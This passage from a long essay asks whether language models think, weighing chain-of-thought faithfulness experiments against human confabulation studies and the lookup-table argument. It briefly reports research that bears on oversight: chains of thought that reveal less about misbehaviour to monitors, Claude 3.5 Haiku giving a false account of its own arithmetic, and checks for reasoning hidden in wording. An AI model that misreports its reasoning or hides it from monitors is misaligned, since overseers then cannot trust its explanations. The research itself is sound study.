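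The narrating model's account is therefore stronger evidence of how it reached its answer when the task is harder. It can produce eight digits of pi from memory, so it may not have used the divisions in its table. If it can't do a long calculation without written steps, the steps it shows are more likely to be the ones it used. That advantage may shrink as models learn to do more without writing. According to a post titled *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI found that its Astra model's chain of thought revealed less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

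### A false account of a successful calculation

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. The trace that showed this was false also showed the model combining an estimate with an exact last digit to get the right sum. The mismatch shows that the model's way of explaining sums is separate from its way of doing them, but not that it did the sum without thinking. People also misdescribe how they reached their conclusions, and we don't usually infer that they reached them without thought.

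The model's false account can't serve as evidence of how it added, and it counts against the claim that the model knew its own method. If thinking requires that kind of self-knowledge, the model didn't meet the requirement here. If thinking requires only that a system work something out, the question is whether looking up "near 36 plus near 60" and "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is a way of working out a sum. The answer doesn't depend on whether the model described both paths accurately, or mentioned them at all.

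## Testing whether the written steps help produce the answer

Deleting the pi program's log, or leaving a zero out of it, doesn't change the digits the program produces, because the program doesn't use the log to calculate them. Shanks calculated from the figures he had written down, so the zero he left out made his later digits of pi wrong.

Most people have used paper the way Shanks did. Someone adding 36 and 59 in columns writes a small 1 above the tens, then reads it when adding the tens. If a friend erases the 1 before then, the person adding may well answer 85 instead of 95.

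A chain of thought may help produce the answer or merely accompany it, and its wording doesn't reveal which. To find out, researchers use interventions, in which they change one part of the process, such as a written step, and check whether the answer changes. Planted hints and the trace of 36 + 59 showed that a model's account can leave out or misdescribe how it got an answer. Whether the model uses its written steps is a separate question, because a step's accuracy doesn't determine whether it affects the answer.

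### Why writing can add computing power

Almost every current language model is a transformer, which passes the text through a fixed stack of layers each time it produces the next small piece of text. A layer can work on every part of the text at once, but it can use only what the layers below have finished. A model with 60 layers therefore gets about 60 rounds of work per piece, whether the question is easy or hard. The model can get around this limit by writing down a partial result, because the next pass can then start from that result at the bottom of the stack.

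The limit matters little for Machin's sum, because no term depends on another. A roomful of clerks could calculate one term each and add them up at the end. The limit matters more for tracking the order of five cups through a hundred instructions, each of which rearranges them. The clerks could combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but longer lists would need more rounds. A transformer has a fixed number of rounds unless it can write. Writing lets it record the order of the cups after each instruction, so it only has to apply one instruction at a time.

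Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, with T written steps, a suitable transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can, without extra layers. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many operations a transformer can perform one after another. The claim that some problems can't be solved without the extra steps rests partly on well-known conjectures. The number of steps also has to grow with the problem, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the transformer gains little if it grows only as fast as the logarithm of the problem's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, so in principle it can do whatever Turing's human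 computer could do with unlimited paper.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers on a problem equivalent to the cups, with 60 possible rearrangements. Models that learned to write down the current order after each instruction solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased these written steps and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60. Models that never learned to write the steps solved short lists but failed on longer ones, and adding layers only changed the length at which they failed.

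These results show how writing can help a transformer. They hold even if the text is false or unreadable, and they don't show that a particular model uses a particular step.

### Cutting the chain short and inserting mistakes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports several interventions on a large model from Anthropic, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one, the researchers cut each chain short after every sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. On algebra problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model could usually have given the same answer without writing the steps.

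The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written steps. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The question is what share of the whole population has at least four, and the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the steps, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the choices, and picked 4.67%. The right figure was still in the question, but the model continued from the wrong one in its steps, much as Shanks did.

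Written steps can affect the answer without improving it. On one set of logic questions, the model's answers depended on the steps more than they did on any other set except algebra, but writing the steps raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Replacing the chain with rows of dots gave the model as many extra passes but no gain in accuracy, so the passes alone weren't what helped. Rewording the chain hardly changed accuracy either, which is evidence that the model wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. After writing a chain, a model less than a tenth of the size changed its answer more often than the large model did on seven of the eight sets. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the large model could already answer more of the questions without a chain. If so, the same chain of thought might help one model produce its answer but only describe an answer that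 another model could reach without it.

### Dots and borrowed steps

Dots can help a model that has learned to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on a number puzzle. Given a list such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, the model has to say whether any three entries add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because the digits in each column add up to 10, which ends in 0. With twelve entries of three digits each, models that had to answer immediately got 66% right, which is close to guessing, while models that processed a row of dots before answering got 100%.

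Each dot gives the model another place to compute. It can add a different pair of entries at each dot, and a later layer can check for a third entry that completes a pair. These additions don't depend on one another, so dots suit this puzzle but wouldn't solve the problem of the cups. Teaching models to use the dots was also hard. They learned from worked solutions that split the puzzle into the same independent additions. When later steps in the training solutions depended on earlier ones, eight of nine models failed to learn to use the dots.

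Some large models now benefit from dots without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations to solve. Putting filler between the question and the answer raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. In another task, the model had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers could read the first number from the model's internal activity at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the total just before the answer. When the model got the total wrong, they could usually still read the two numbers but not the total.

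Brauer and colleagues also copied the activity at the dots from one system of equations into another. This changed the answer about 35% of the time, although only about 6% of the answers became the answer to the other problem. The model was using the dots' positions to calculate, even though the dots tell a reader nothing. Recent models can also solve more hard problems without written steps than earlier models could, so the absence of written steps is weak evidence that a model isn't thinking.

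In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit from steps that, unlike dots, look meaningful and so could mislead a reader. They trained small models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm exploring it square by square, and a correct path. For some models, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record for a different maze.

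| What the training examples contained | Correct paths through new mazes |
|---|---|
| Maze and path only | 10.0% |
| Maze, correct search record and path | 79.9% |
| Maze, search record from another maze, and path | 83.3% |

The models trained on shuffled records wrote similarly irrelevant records before answering, and none of their correct answers followed a valid search. On mazes with open, cave-like spaces, a model trained on shuffled records found 95.4% of the paths, compared with 62.1% for one trained on correct records. Training on a mix of correct and shuffled records gave lower accuracy than training on either alone, so the records' consistency seems to have mattered more than their relevance.

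In this experiment, which Quanta Magazine describes as replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones, the replacement took place in training, not while a trained model was solving a maze. A model trained on correct traces might well go wrong if it were given a trace of another maze while solving one. The experiment shows that writing steps can help even when the steps make no sense as an account of the problem, but it doesn't show how they help. The models may have used the irrelevant text much as the other models used dots.

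### How many of the steps matter

Maze records and number puzzles are unlike the chains that people usually read. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested individual steps in a model's solutions to ordinary mathematics problems. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked the model to answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, because a useful step can seem to have no effect if another step repeats its content. They called a step decorative if its average effect was no more than half a percentage point.

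In the version of the paper that covers models from 2026, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were checks. In one example, the researchers altered numbers earlier in the chain but left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. In another, it followed the check and recovered.

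This measure may miss part of what a step does, because the model has to answer immediately. A step such as "Try the other formula" might help only by making the model write something better later, and the measure would not count that. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains left accuracy largely intact, but the model had already written the other half with those steps in view. Their next experiment, in which they trained a model on shortened chains, partly addresses this problem. The model's average chain on a set of competition problems fell from 732 pieces of text to 488 while its accuracy stayed at 88%, so about a third of what it used to write was unnecessary on those problems.

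A model can still need its chain of steps even when many of the individual steps are unnecessary. When He and colleagues erased whole chains that open models had written for competition mathematics, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the smaller pieces of text that make up the sentences reduced it as much as erasing the whole chain. Sentence order matters while the model is writing, because later sentences build on earlier ones, but a finished chain often states the answer, and the model can find it there even when the sentences are shuffled. Erasing the chain also removes any stated answer, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure the value of the intermediate steps alone.

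In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) studied how models use the partial results they write down. They showed seven models 20 to 60 letters, one at a time, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. When the models answered at once, they did little better than guessing and relied too much on the last few letters. When they wrote out steps first, they did better, and early letters influenced the answer about as much as late ones. In several chains that the researchers examined closely, the models went back through the letters, wrote down running counts and sometimes recounted. At the final answer, part of each model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text) went to those counts.

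That looks very much like carrying a 1. But Xue and colleagues chose these chains as illustrations, and they warn that attention to a count doesn't prove the count affected the answer. They propose testing this by altering the counts, but have not yet done so.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect written counts to help. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) used a simplified model of how information flows through a transformer to prove that the number of written pieces needed to decide whether a list has more 1s than 0s grows in proportion to the list's length. Leading reasoning models failed on this and similar tasks when the researchers limited them to shorter chains.

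### Whether the text deserves to be called thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, want researchers to stop calling these texts "reasoning traces" or "thinking". They accept that the texts raise accuracy but deny that a reader can rely on them to reach the answer by steps that make sense. Training typically rewards a correct final answer regardless of the steps before it, so it does little to make those steps valid. A long text is also not a reliable sign of a hard problem. A model trained on complicated mazes often produced extremely long search records for an empty grid, where the path is obvious.

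They also discuss DeepSeek's R1, whose developers pointed to an "aha" in one of its chains as a sign of sudden realisation. A person may say "aha" because something has just changed in her mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the only difference in the model's next pass is one more piece of text. This doesn't show that the "aha" is unimportant, since a small 1 carried above the tens column is also only one more mark on the page, and it can change the answer. An intervention could test whether the "aha" changes how the model continues.

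Their practical worry, that the steps can lead people to trust wrong answers, is more convincing. In an experiment by members of the group, showing people a model's steps made them trust its answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong. The paper suggests treating the chain as an addition to the question that makes a correct answer more likely, regardless of what it means to a reader. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that it resembles mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, when the words hardly matter.

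Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend the usual vocabulary, at least for "reasoning". They argue that a model which imitates a person thinking out loud, tests the result and revises it is carrying out a form of reasoning, because this process solves problems that used to require human reasoning. They say that these models, unlike a parrot, gain information from their own output, but they don't claim that the models understand what they write. They regard this as one part of what human reasoners do, and a brittle part, because the models lack common sense and experience of the world. Problems that look alike on paper but involve different causes may therefore mislead a model.

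Their argument requires the model to use and revise its written steps, and the experiments suggest that it does so in some cases but not others. In the cups problem, each step works from the order written in the previous one, and without the chain the model can only guess. In the maze experiment, a reader could not find the path from the irrelevant record. Chains about ordinary mathematics seem to contain both kinds of step, so neither "thinking" nor "mumbling" describes them all.

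Even if we don't call the text thinking, the model might still be thinking, just as Shanks could be thinking when his paper was not. If thinking is operating with signs, as Wittgenstein remarked, then whether the model thinks depends on what it does with the text, which is what the interventions examine.

But using written steps can't be enough to show that a program is thinking. A programmer could make the pi program keep its figures only in the log and read the last line before each new division. Deleting a line would then ruin the digits, just as it would have for Shanks. The program would still perform the same divisions, so someone who had denied that it was thinking would have no reason to change their mind. Kempt and Lavie could reply that this program never tests or revises a line. Their case would then depend mainly on revision, and a correct check in a chain is evidence of revision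 only if the model acts on it.

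## Putting the same questions to people

We know that people think, so if people often fail a test, failing it can't show that a machine doesn't think. Decades before researchers planted hints in questions for language models, psychologists began using much the same method to test people's explanations of their own choices. They arranged for something to influence a choice, asked people for their reasons, and checked whether those reasons included the influence.

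### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study they ran in a shop under the guise of a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. In a paper published the next year, Wilson and Nisbett wrote that most people had cited qualities such as the knit, the weave or the sheerness. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or "were dealing with a madman".

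People also name influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Students found the passage about equally moving with or without the description, with no detectable difference, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. The other students were shown the description afterwards and predicted that it would have had much the same effect.

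Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a cause often rely on everyday theories about what tends to cause what, instead of searching their memory. An outsider could apply these theories just as well. People's answers are therefore right when the real cause is obvious.

The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that other causes may have mattered more. A shopper could also have been right that the right-hand pair felt smoother to her, without knowing that its position made it feel that way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the study rest on a mistaken idea of what introspection is supposed to be about. Nobody can tell which shoppers were influenced by position, because some would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway.

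### A shovel for the chicken shed

In some neurological patients, researchers can identify the cause of a single choice. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech. It also receives what the eyes see on the right and controls the right hand. The right half does the same for the left side.

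In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They flashed two pictures at once, so that the left half of his brain received a chicken's claw and the right half a snowy scene. He had to pick matching pictures from a set in full view. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

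The speaking half of P.S.'s brain had no information about the snow. He could see that he had picked a shovel, and he gave a reason that would have explained the choice. Gazzaniga attributed such answers to a process he called the interpreter, and thought that people with intact brains have it too.

Few people have had this operation, so their explanations may not be typical. But P.S. correctly matched a shovel to snow, which takes a little thought, and his false explanation of the choice was not evidence that he hadn't thought about it.

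### Switched photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found people with intact brains doing something similar. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

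People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed. When people had unlimited time and the two faces looked quite different, they immediately noticed no more than 27% of the switches.

Some of the explanations can't have been true. In one of the paper's examples, a man who had chosen a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair, which only the other woman had. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they now held. Many explanations were too general to fit one face better than the other.

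Independent raters compared the explanations of switched choices with explanations of genuine ones and found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. A listener could not have used any of these to tell which explanations were false. This doesn't show that the explanations of genuine choices were also false, though Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility.

According to Johansson, as reported in The Psychologist, interviews afterwards showed that people had missed the switch, rather than noticed it and been too polite to say so. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports similar results with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

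However, choosing a face or a jam isn't much like calculating pi, because it involves few steps that a person could report. People may explain themselves more accurately when there are steps to report.

### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that they do. Simon had a stake in the question, since his comparison of GPS with a student depended on the student's spoken record. He and Ericsson reasoned that whatever a person is attending to is in short-term memory, which holds a few items for a short time, and that people can report what is there. They expected reports to be reliable under these conditions:

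- The person speaks during the task or immediately afterwards.
- The person says whatever comes to mind and doesn't try to explain it, because explaining means attending to things that the task didn't require.
- The report is about one particular occasion, not about how the person generally does such tasks.
- The person attended to the information in the first place, which excludes how we recognise a face and steps that have become automatic.

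Researchers asked the shoppers in the stocking study about something none of them had ever attended to. The effect of position shows up only in a comparison of how often people chose each pair, and none of them made that comparison.

The wording of a question matters too. Anyone can say yes when an experimenter asks, "Did you use X as a subgoal?" But if a person says without prompting, "First I was trying to get X", and X fits the rest of the solution, the remark is harder to explain unless X was part of the process.

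Ericsson and Simon cited experiments in which people sorted cards and stated their rule each time. In one analysis of 34,408 trials, people put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would only 11 times. In another study, the reason they gave did not match the placement in 2 of 1,962 cases. These results are impressive, but the rules were short and people stated them close to the moment they placed the card. In harder tasks, people tend to say less or stop talking.

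A later review by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did, while having to describe or explain their thoughts tended to help. This supports the distinction between the two. A student who thinks aloud is therefore probably solving the problem much as he would in silence, though what he says may still be incomplete or untrue.

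The two sides in this dispute agree about a good deal, although *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats it as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people often have no access to their motives. Both sides could agree that a student who says "I'll try rule 8" is probably about to try it, even if he doesn't know what made him think of it.

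A language model's chain of thought resembles thinking aloud because it comes before the answer, while an explanation the model gives afterwards is more like the shoppers' explanations. But Ericsson and Simon trusted thinking aloud because of how human short-term memory works, so their argument doesn't establish that a chain of thought reflects how a model reaches its answer. That requires separate evidence, such as the experiments that changed the written steps.

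### Skill without an account

Even under good conditions, people can't report steps that they no longer attend to. In Ericsson and Simon's example, someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head may be able to report 315, a carried 3, and the answer, 765. Someone who adds 3 and 4 can report little except those numbers and the 7, because adults recall the answer. Practice also makes the steps of longer tasks faster and harder to report, so a beginner can say more about a task than someone who does it better. Someone practised at mental arithmetic is therefore more like the silent pi program than the logging one.

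People can also lose the ability to do arithmetic and still be able to explain it. In *Discovery as Collaboration*, Donald Michie, a computer scientist and one of Turing's closest associates, retells the case of Bill, a patient of the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran. After a small stroke, Bill thought that 17 minus 3 was 12, but he still knew that the answer had to be smaller than 17, and he understood ideas such as infinity. Michie concluded that we do arithmetic by an unconscious process, which we train deliberately as children and later lose touch with.

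It is harder to deny that expert judgement is thinking than to deny that recalling 7 is, and experts can't always explain their judgements either. Michie's example is a chess endgame in which White has a king and a pawn that is about to become a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. Grandmasters can tell whether White is winning with almost perfect accuracy, but they are far from being able to justify every verdict completely. In the 1980s, A. D. Shapiro built a program that learned this endgame from a chess master's examples and could give both the verdict and the reasons.

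Michie argued in *Turing's Test and Conscious Thought* (1992) that a test based only on verbal answers misses important parts of human thinking. A review of *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2* describes his related point about superarticulacy, that a machine with an expert's skill might explain it so well that an interrogator in Turing's game would realise it wasn't human. Human experts are often bad at explaining their skill, which made it hard for programmers to copy.

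Anyone who judges thinking by the quality of the explanation has to rank Shapiro's program above the grandmasters. Michie came close to doing so when he credited the program with a deeper understanding of this one endgame than any unaided person has, though the grandmasters can also play the rest of the game.

Mathematicians have similar experiences. According to Times Higher Education's *Guided Turing* (1997), the logician Robin Gandy described a flash of insight in which he could see that something was true but couldn't say rigorously how. It would be strange to say that he wasn't thinking until he had written out the steps.

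In a letter to Michie, McCarthy (1990), another pioneer of artificial intelligence, agreed that people observe their own mental processes very patchily. He guessed that some better forms of introspection were feasible but had not evolved, and he saw every reason to build them into programs. If he was right, describing one's own steps is a separate ability from thinking, and a designer could add it to a thinking machine or leave it out.

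### Whether human errors excuse machine errors

When a language model gives a false account of itself, people often cite such studies to argue that this shouldn't count against the model, because humans do it too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a false account shows that no thinking took place. If Claude 3.5 Haiku wasn't thinking because it falsely said it carried the 1, then P.S. wasn't thinking when he chose the shovel. It would be unfair to apply that rule only to machines, or to demand a complete account from a chess program when grandmasters can't give one.

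People's reports were never our main reason for believing that they think. If a woman loses her speech after a stroke, she can't report any steps, but her family don't conclude that she has stopped thinking. This weakens a further argument some people make, that we should accept that a machine thinks despite its unreliable reports because we accept that humans think despite theirs.

People have other grounds for believing that other people think. Each of us knows that we ourselves think, and other people have the same kind of brain, which developed in much the same way. Our own case would be weak evidence about strangers if they resembled us only in what they said, but it is much stronger evidence because they also share the organ that we think with. Stevan Harnad asks in *Can a machine be conscious?* whether anyone would doubt that a human clone was conscious if scientists had built it molecule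 by molecule. He is asking about consciousness, but the answer is probably the same for thinking, and few people would need the clone to explain its reasoning before they accepted that it thinks.

Shared biology is a reason to believe that people think. A machine's lack of it doesn't show that the machine can't think, but anyone who claims that it does will need other evidence, and a step report may be a large part of that evidence. If so, an ambiguous report weakens the case for the machine much more than the case for a person, just as ambiguous spots matter more to a doctor diagnosing measles from the spots alone than to one who also has a positive blood test.

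People's actions are evidence too. A shopper who is wrong about why she chose the stockings can still count her change and find her way home. In *Could There be a Turing Test for Qualia?*, Schweizer notes that Turing defended his test by comparing it with the evidence we have about other people. Schweizer follows the same reasoning but considers conversation much too weak, so he would require a machine to match what people can do with their bodies as well as what they can say.

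A language model's errors may also resemble ours simply because it learned to explain things from people's writing, and so often gives the explanation a person would expect. "I carried the 1" is what an outsider would guess, just as an outsider would guess that a shopper chose stockings for their weave. If Claude had instead said, before anyone had traced the computation, that it estimated a total near 92 and separately worked out that the last digit was 5, the report would have been hard to dismiss as imitation.

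## Weighing the evidence in four cases

How easily a report can be dismissed as imitation depends on how likely the program would be to give it if the program were thinking, compared with if it weren't. Probability theory has a rule for using that comparison.

### The rule

The rule is easiest to state in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour of a claim for every four against it, or a probability of 20%.

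odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

Suppose a printout of pi came either from Machin's method or from the method with the row of 2s, and the odds are even. Correct digits are equally probable with either method, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. Then somebody finds the figure 426,666 in the program's memory. If the probability of finding it is 0.99 with Machin's method and 0.001 with the other, the ratio is 990, and the odds become 990 to 1 in favour of Machin's method.

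Those probabilities, and all the ones about thinking that follow, are illustrative. Doctors can count how many patients with and without measles have Koplik spots. But nobody has a set of programs known to think and another set known not to, so the probabilities about thinking have to come from judgement. The rule is still useful because people using it have to say how likely the same report would be if they were wrong.

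They also have to say what they mean by thinking. For now, "thinking" will mean reaching conclusions because of the reasons for them, which is roughly what the taking condition requires.

### Three programs with known code

Ben has read the logging program's code and gives odds of 1 to 99 that it thinks. He then reads the table it prints. The code determines every character of the table, so the probability of seeing it is 1 if the program thinks and 1 if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so Ben's odds stay at 1 to 99. Someone who counts careful division as thinking might start at 99 to 1, and the table wouldn't change those odds either.

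The scripted program's code also determines what it prints, so the ratio is again 1, even though "This one is tiny, so I am nearly done" sounds more like thinking than a row of figures does. The ratio is also 1 for the silent program, which was certain to print no report. All three programs do the same divisions, so Ben should give them the same odds.

Anna hasn't seen the code, but if she has reason to trust the log, she can learn from it that the program divides repeatedly by 25 and subtracts a second series. Once Ben shows her the code, she can see all of this there and no longer needs the log to learn it. The log could still show that a faulty chip had spoiled a division, but that has no bearing on whether the program thinks.

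Although a language model is also a program, its words can be evidence for us in a way that the pi program's words can't be for Ben. If the model's random choices are held constant, its billions of internal numbers fix every word it writes. For anyone who could work out what those numbers imply, the ratio would be 1, as it is for Ben, and the model's explanation would add nothing. But nobody can do this, and even a developer with a complete copy of the model may not know whether it will sum a series or recall the digits.

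### A fluent explanation, then tests

Suppose the odds that the narrating model thinks are 1 to 4, and it then gives eight correct digits and a clear account of Machin's formula. The probability of it explaining itself this well might be 0.95 if it thinks and still 0.90 if it doesn't, because it learned from people's explanations of the same formula. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives 1.06 to 4, so the probability that the model thinks rises from 20% to 21%.

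Asking for nine more explanations wouldn't help much. Once a model has explained one sum fluently, it will very likely explain the next one fluently whether or not it thinks, since the same training prepared it for both. Each new ratio has to take account of the explanations already given, so multiplying by 1.06 ten times, which would bring the probability to 30%, would overstate the evidence.

Now suppose researchers change some of the model's written steps, and its answers change as the explanation implies they should. They also ask new why-questions, such as what replaces 1/239 if the formula begins with 1/4, and the model works out 79/401. A model that has already explained itself fluently might have a 0.8 probability of passing these tests if it thinks and 0.2 if it doesn't. Passing them would then multiply the odds that it thinks by 4, making them about even.

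| Program | Evidence | Probability if it thinks | Probability if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Prints no report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logging | Prints the table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scripted | Prints its remarks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrating model | Explains itself fluently | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Narrating model | Then passes the tests | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

This result depends heavily on the 0.2 probability that a model passes without thinking. The final probability would be 30% if that figure were 0.5, and 81% if it were 0.05. A model that doesn't think might pass because the new questions resemble its training text, or because changing a step disturbs the computation for reasons unrelated to the step's content. A good test is therefore one that a program is very unlikely to pass without thinking.

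If the model failed the tests, the ratio under the original figures would be 0.2 divided by 0.8, and the probability that it is thinking would drop to about 6%. It would be unwise to lower the probability much further, since people who are certainly thinking also give false accounts of their reasons.

### The same sum for consciousness

Someone who believes that thinking requires consciousness can use the same rule, starting from the same odds of 1 to 4. A fluent explanation again raises the probability that the model thinks to about 21%. Its overall chance of passing the tests is still about one in three, because that doesn't depend on how we define thinking. But there is no obvious reason why consciousness would make the model much better at finding 79/401. The probability of passing might be 0.35 if it is conscious and 0.32 if it isn't, a ratio of 1.09. After both pieces of evidence, the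 probability that it thinks in this sense is about 22%.

Someone whose theory says that anything guided by reasons has experiences would choose figures closer to 0.8 and 0.2. The case for consciousness would then depend mostly on the theory, and the tests would show only that the theory applied.

For someone who requires original meaning, the ratio depends on where that meaning comes from. If it comes from a symbol's role in inference, the why-questions test for it fairly directly. If it comes from a history of selection, the evidence to check is the developers' training records, and the model's explanation adds little to them.

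### The giant lookup table

To estimate how likely a program that doesn't think is to produce a report, we have to consider the different ways it could do so. A rival explanation substantially lowers the ratio only if it is reasonably likely to be true and would make the report likely.

A lookup table is a well-known rival to thinking as an explanation for a program's report, because it could produce any report. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine that stores a response to every possible input and looks up the right one. They thought such a machine could pass Turing's test without fitting our usual idea of thinking. Jack Copeland quotes them in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper.

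Block worked out the idea in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one person always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine finds the conversations that begin with what the interrogator has typed, picks one and prints its next line. If the interrogator asks why the second term of the series has a 3 in it, the machine gives a good explanation because a programmer wrote one. Block said that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers. He compared it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

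The table would have to be enormous. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences an hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, hour-long conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted what an interrogator could type in up to 500 characters, using mostly common words, and got about 10³⁶⁷ possibilities for each turn. Over 50 turns, that gives (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰, or 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but the difference hardly matters.) The volume of the observable universe is only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

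Even addition can require a table too large to build. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque imagines a person who can't add but has a book listing the total of every possible set of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book would need (10¹⁰)²⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, entries, while Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber estimated how much information matter could physically hold, and according to Levesque, those estimates also fall well short of what the book would need.

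But a pamphlet could do the same job. Levesque's version contains the sums of all pairs of single digits and rules for working through columns. To add 7 to 185, the person looks up 7 and 5, finds 12 and keeps the 2. He then looks up 1 and 8, finds 09 and keeps the 9. Finally he looks up 1 and 0, finds 01 and keeps the 1, which gives 192. Levesque says that anyone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if he doesn't realise that the marks are numbers. Dretske would disagree, since he denied that calculators add. Still, the example shows that a program that can answer enough unforeseen questions must work out its answers from smaller parts, because it can't have stored every answer.

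Block accepted that his machine might be impossible to build, but replied that it only had to be logically possible. Logical possibility is enough to refute a definition, because if thinking were by definition the capacity to reply sensibly, even an imaginary machine couldn't have that capacity without thinking. Copeland answers that Turing offered a test for the actual world, not a definition, and that no such table exists. Both can be right. In the sum for the narrating model, the full table would answer well, but its probability is practically zero, so it adds practically nothing to the 0.2. A small table is more plausible, because it would only have to hold eight digits of pi and a stock explanation.

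McDermott doubts that we can dismiss even the full table as unintelligent. If actors filled it in by imagining every conversation, he thinks the interrogator would really be talking to the actors after a delay. So he imagines making the table instead from a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. A compiler, a program that translates or rewrites other programs, replaces the model's loops with separate instructions for each case. Since the conversation can last only an hour, enough rewriting would turn the whole program into a table. The replies never change, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would stop being intelligent.

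A compiler could change the pi program in a similar way. It could write out the eight steps separately, then do the divisions in advance, leaving a program that only prints 31,415,927. The output stays the same after each change, but the final program does no division. A series of changes can therefore remove a process without affecting the output, and McDermott's argument doesn't rule out that this happens to Aunt Bertha's thinking.

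### Learned imitation

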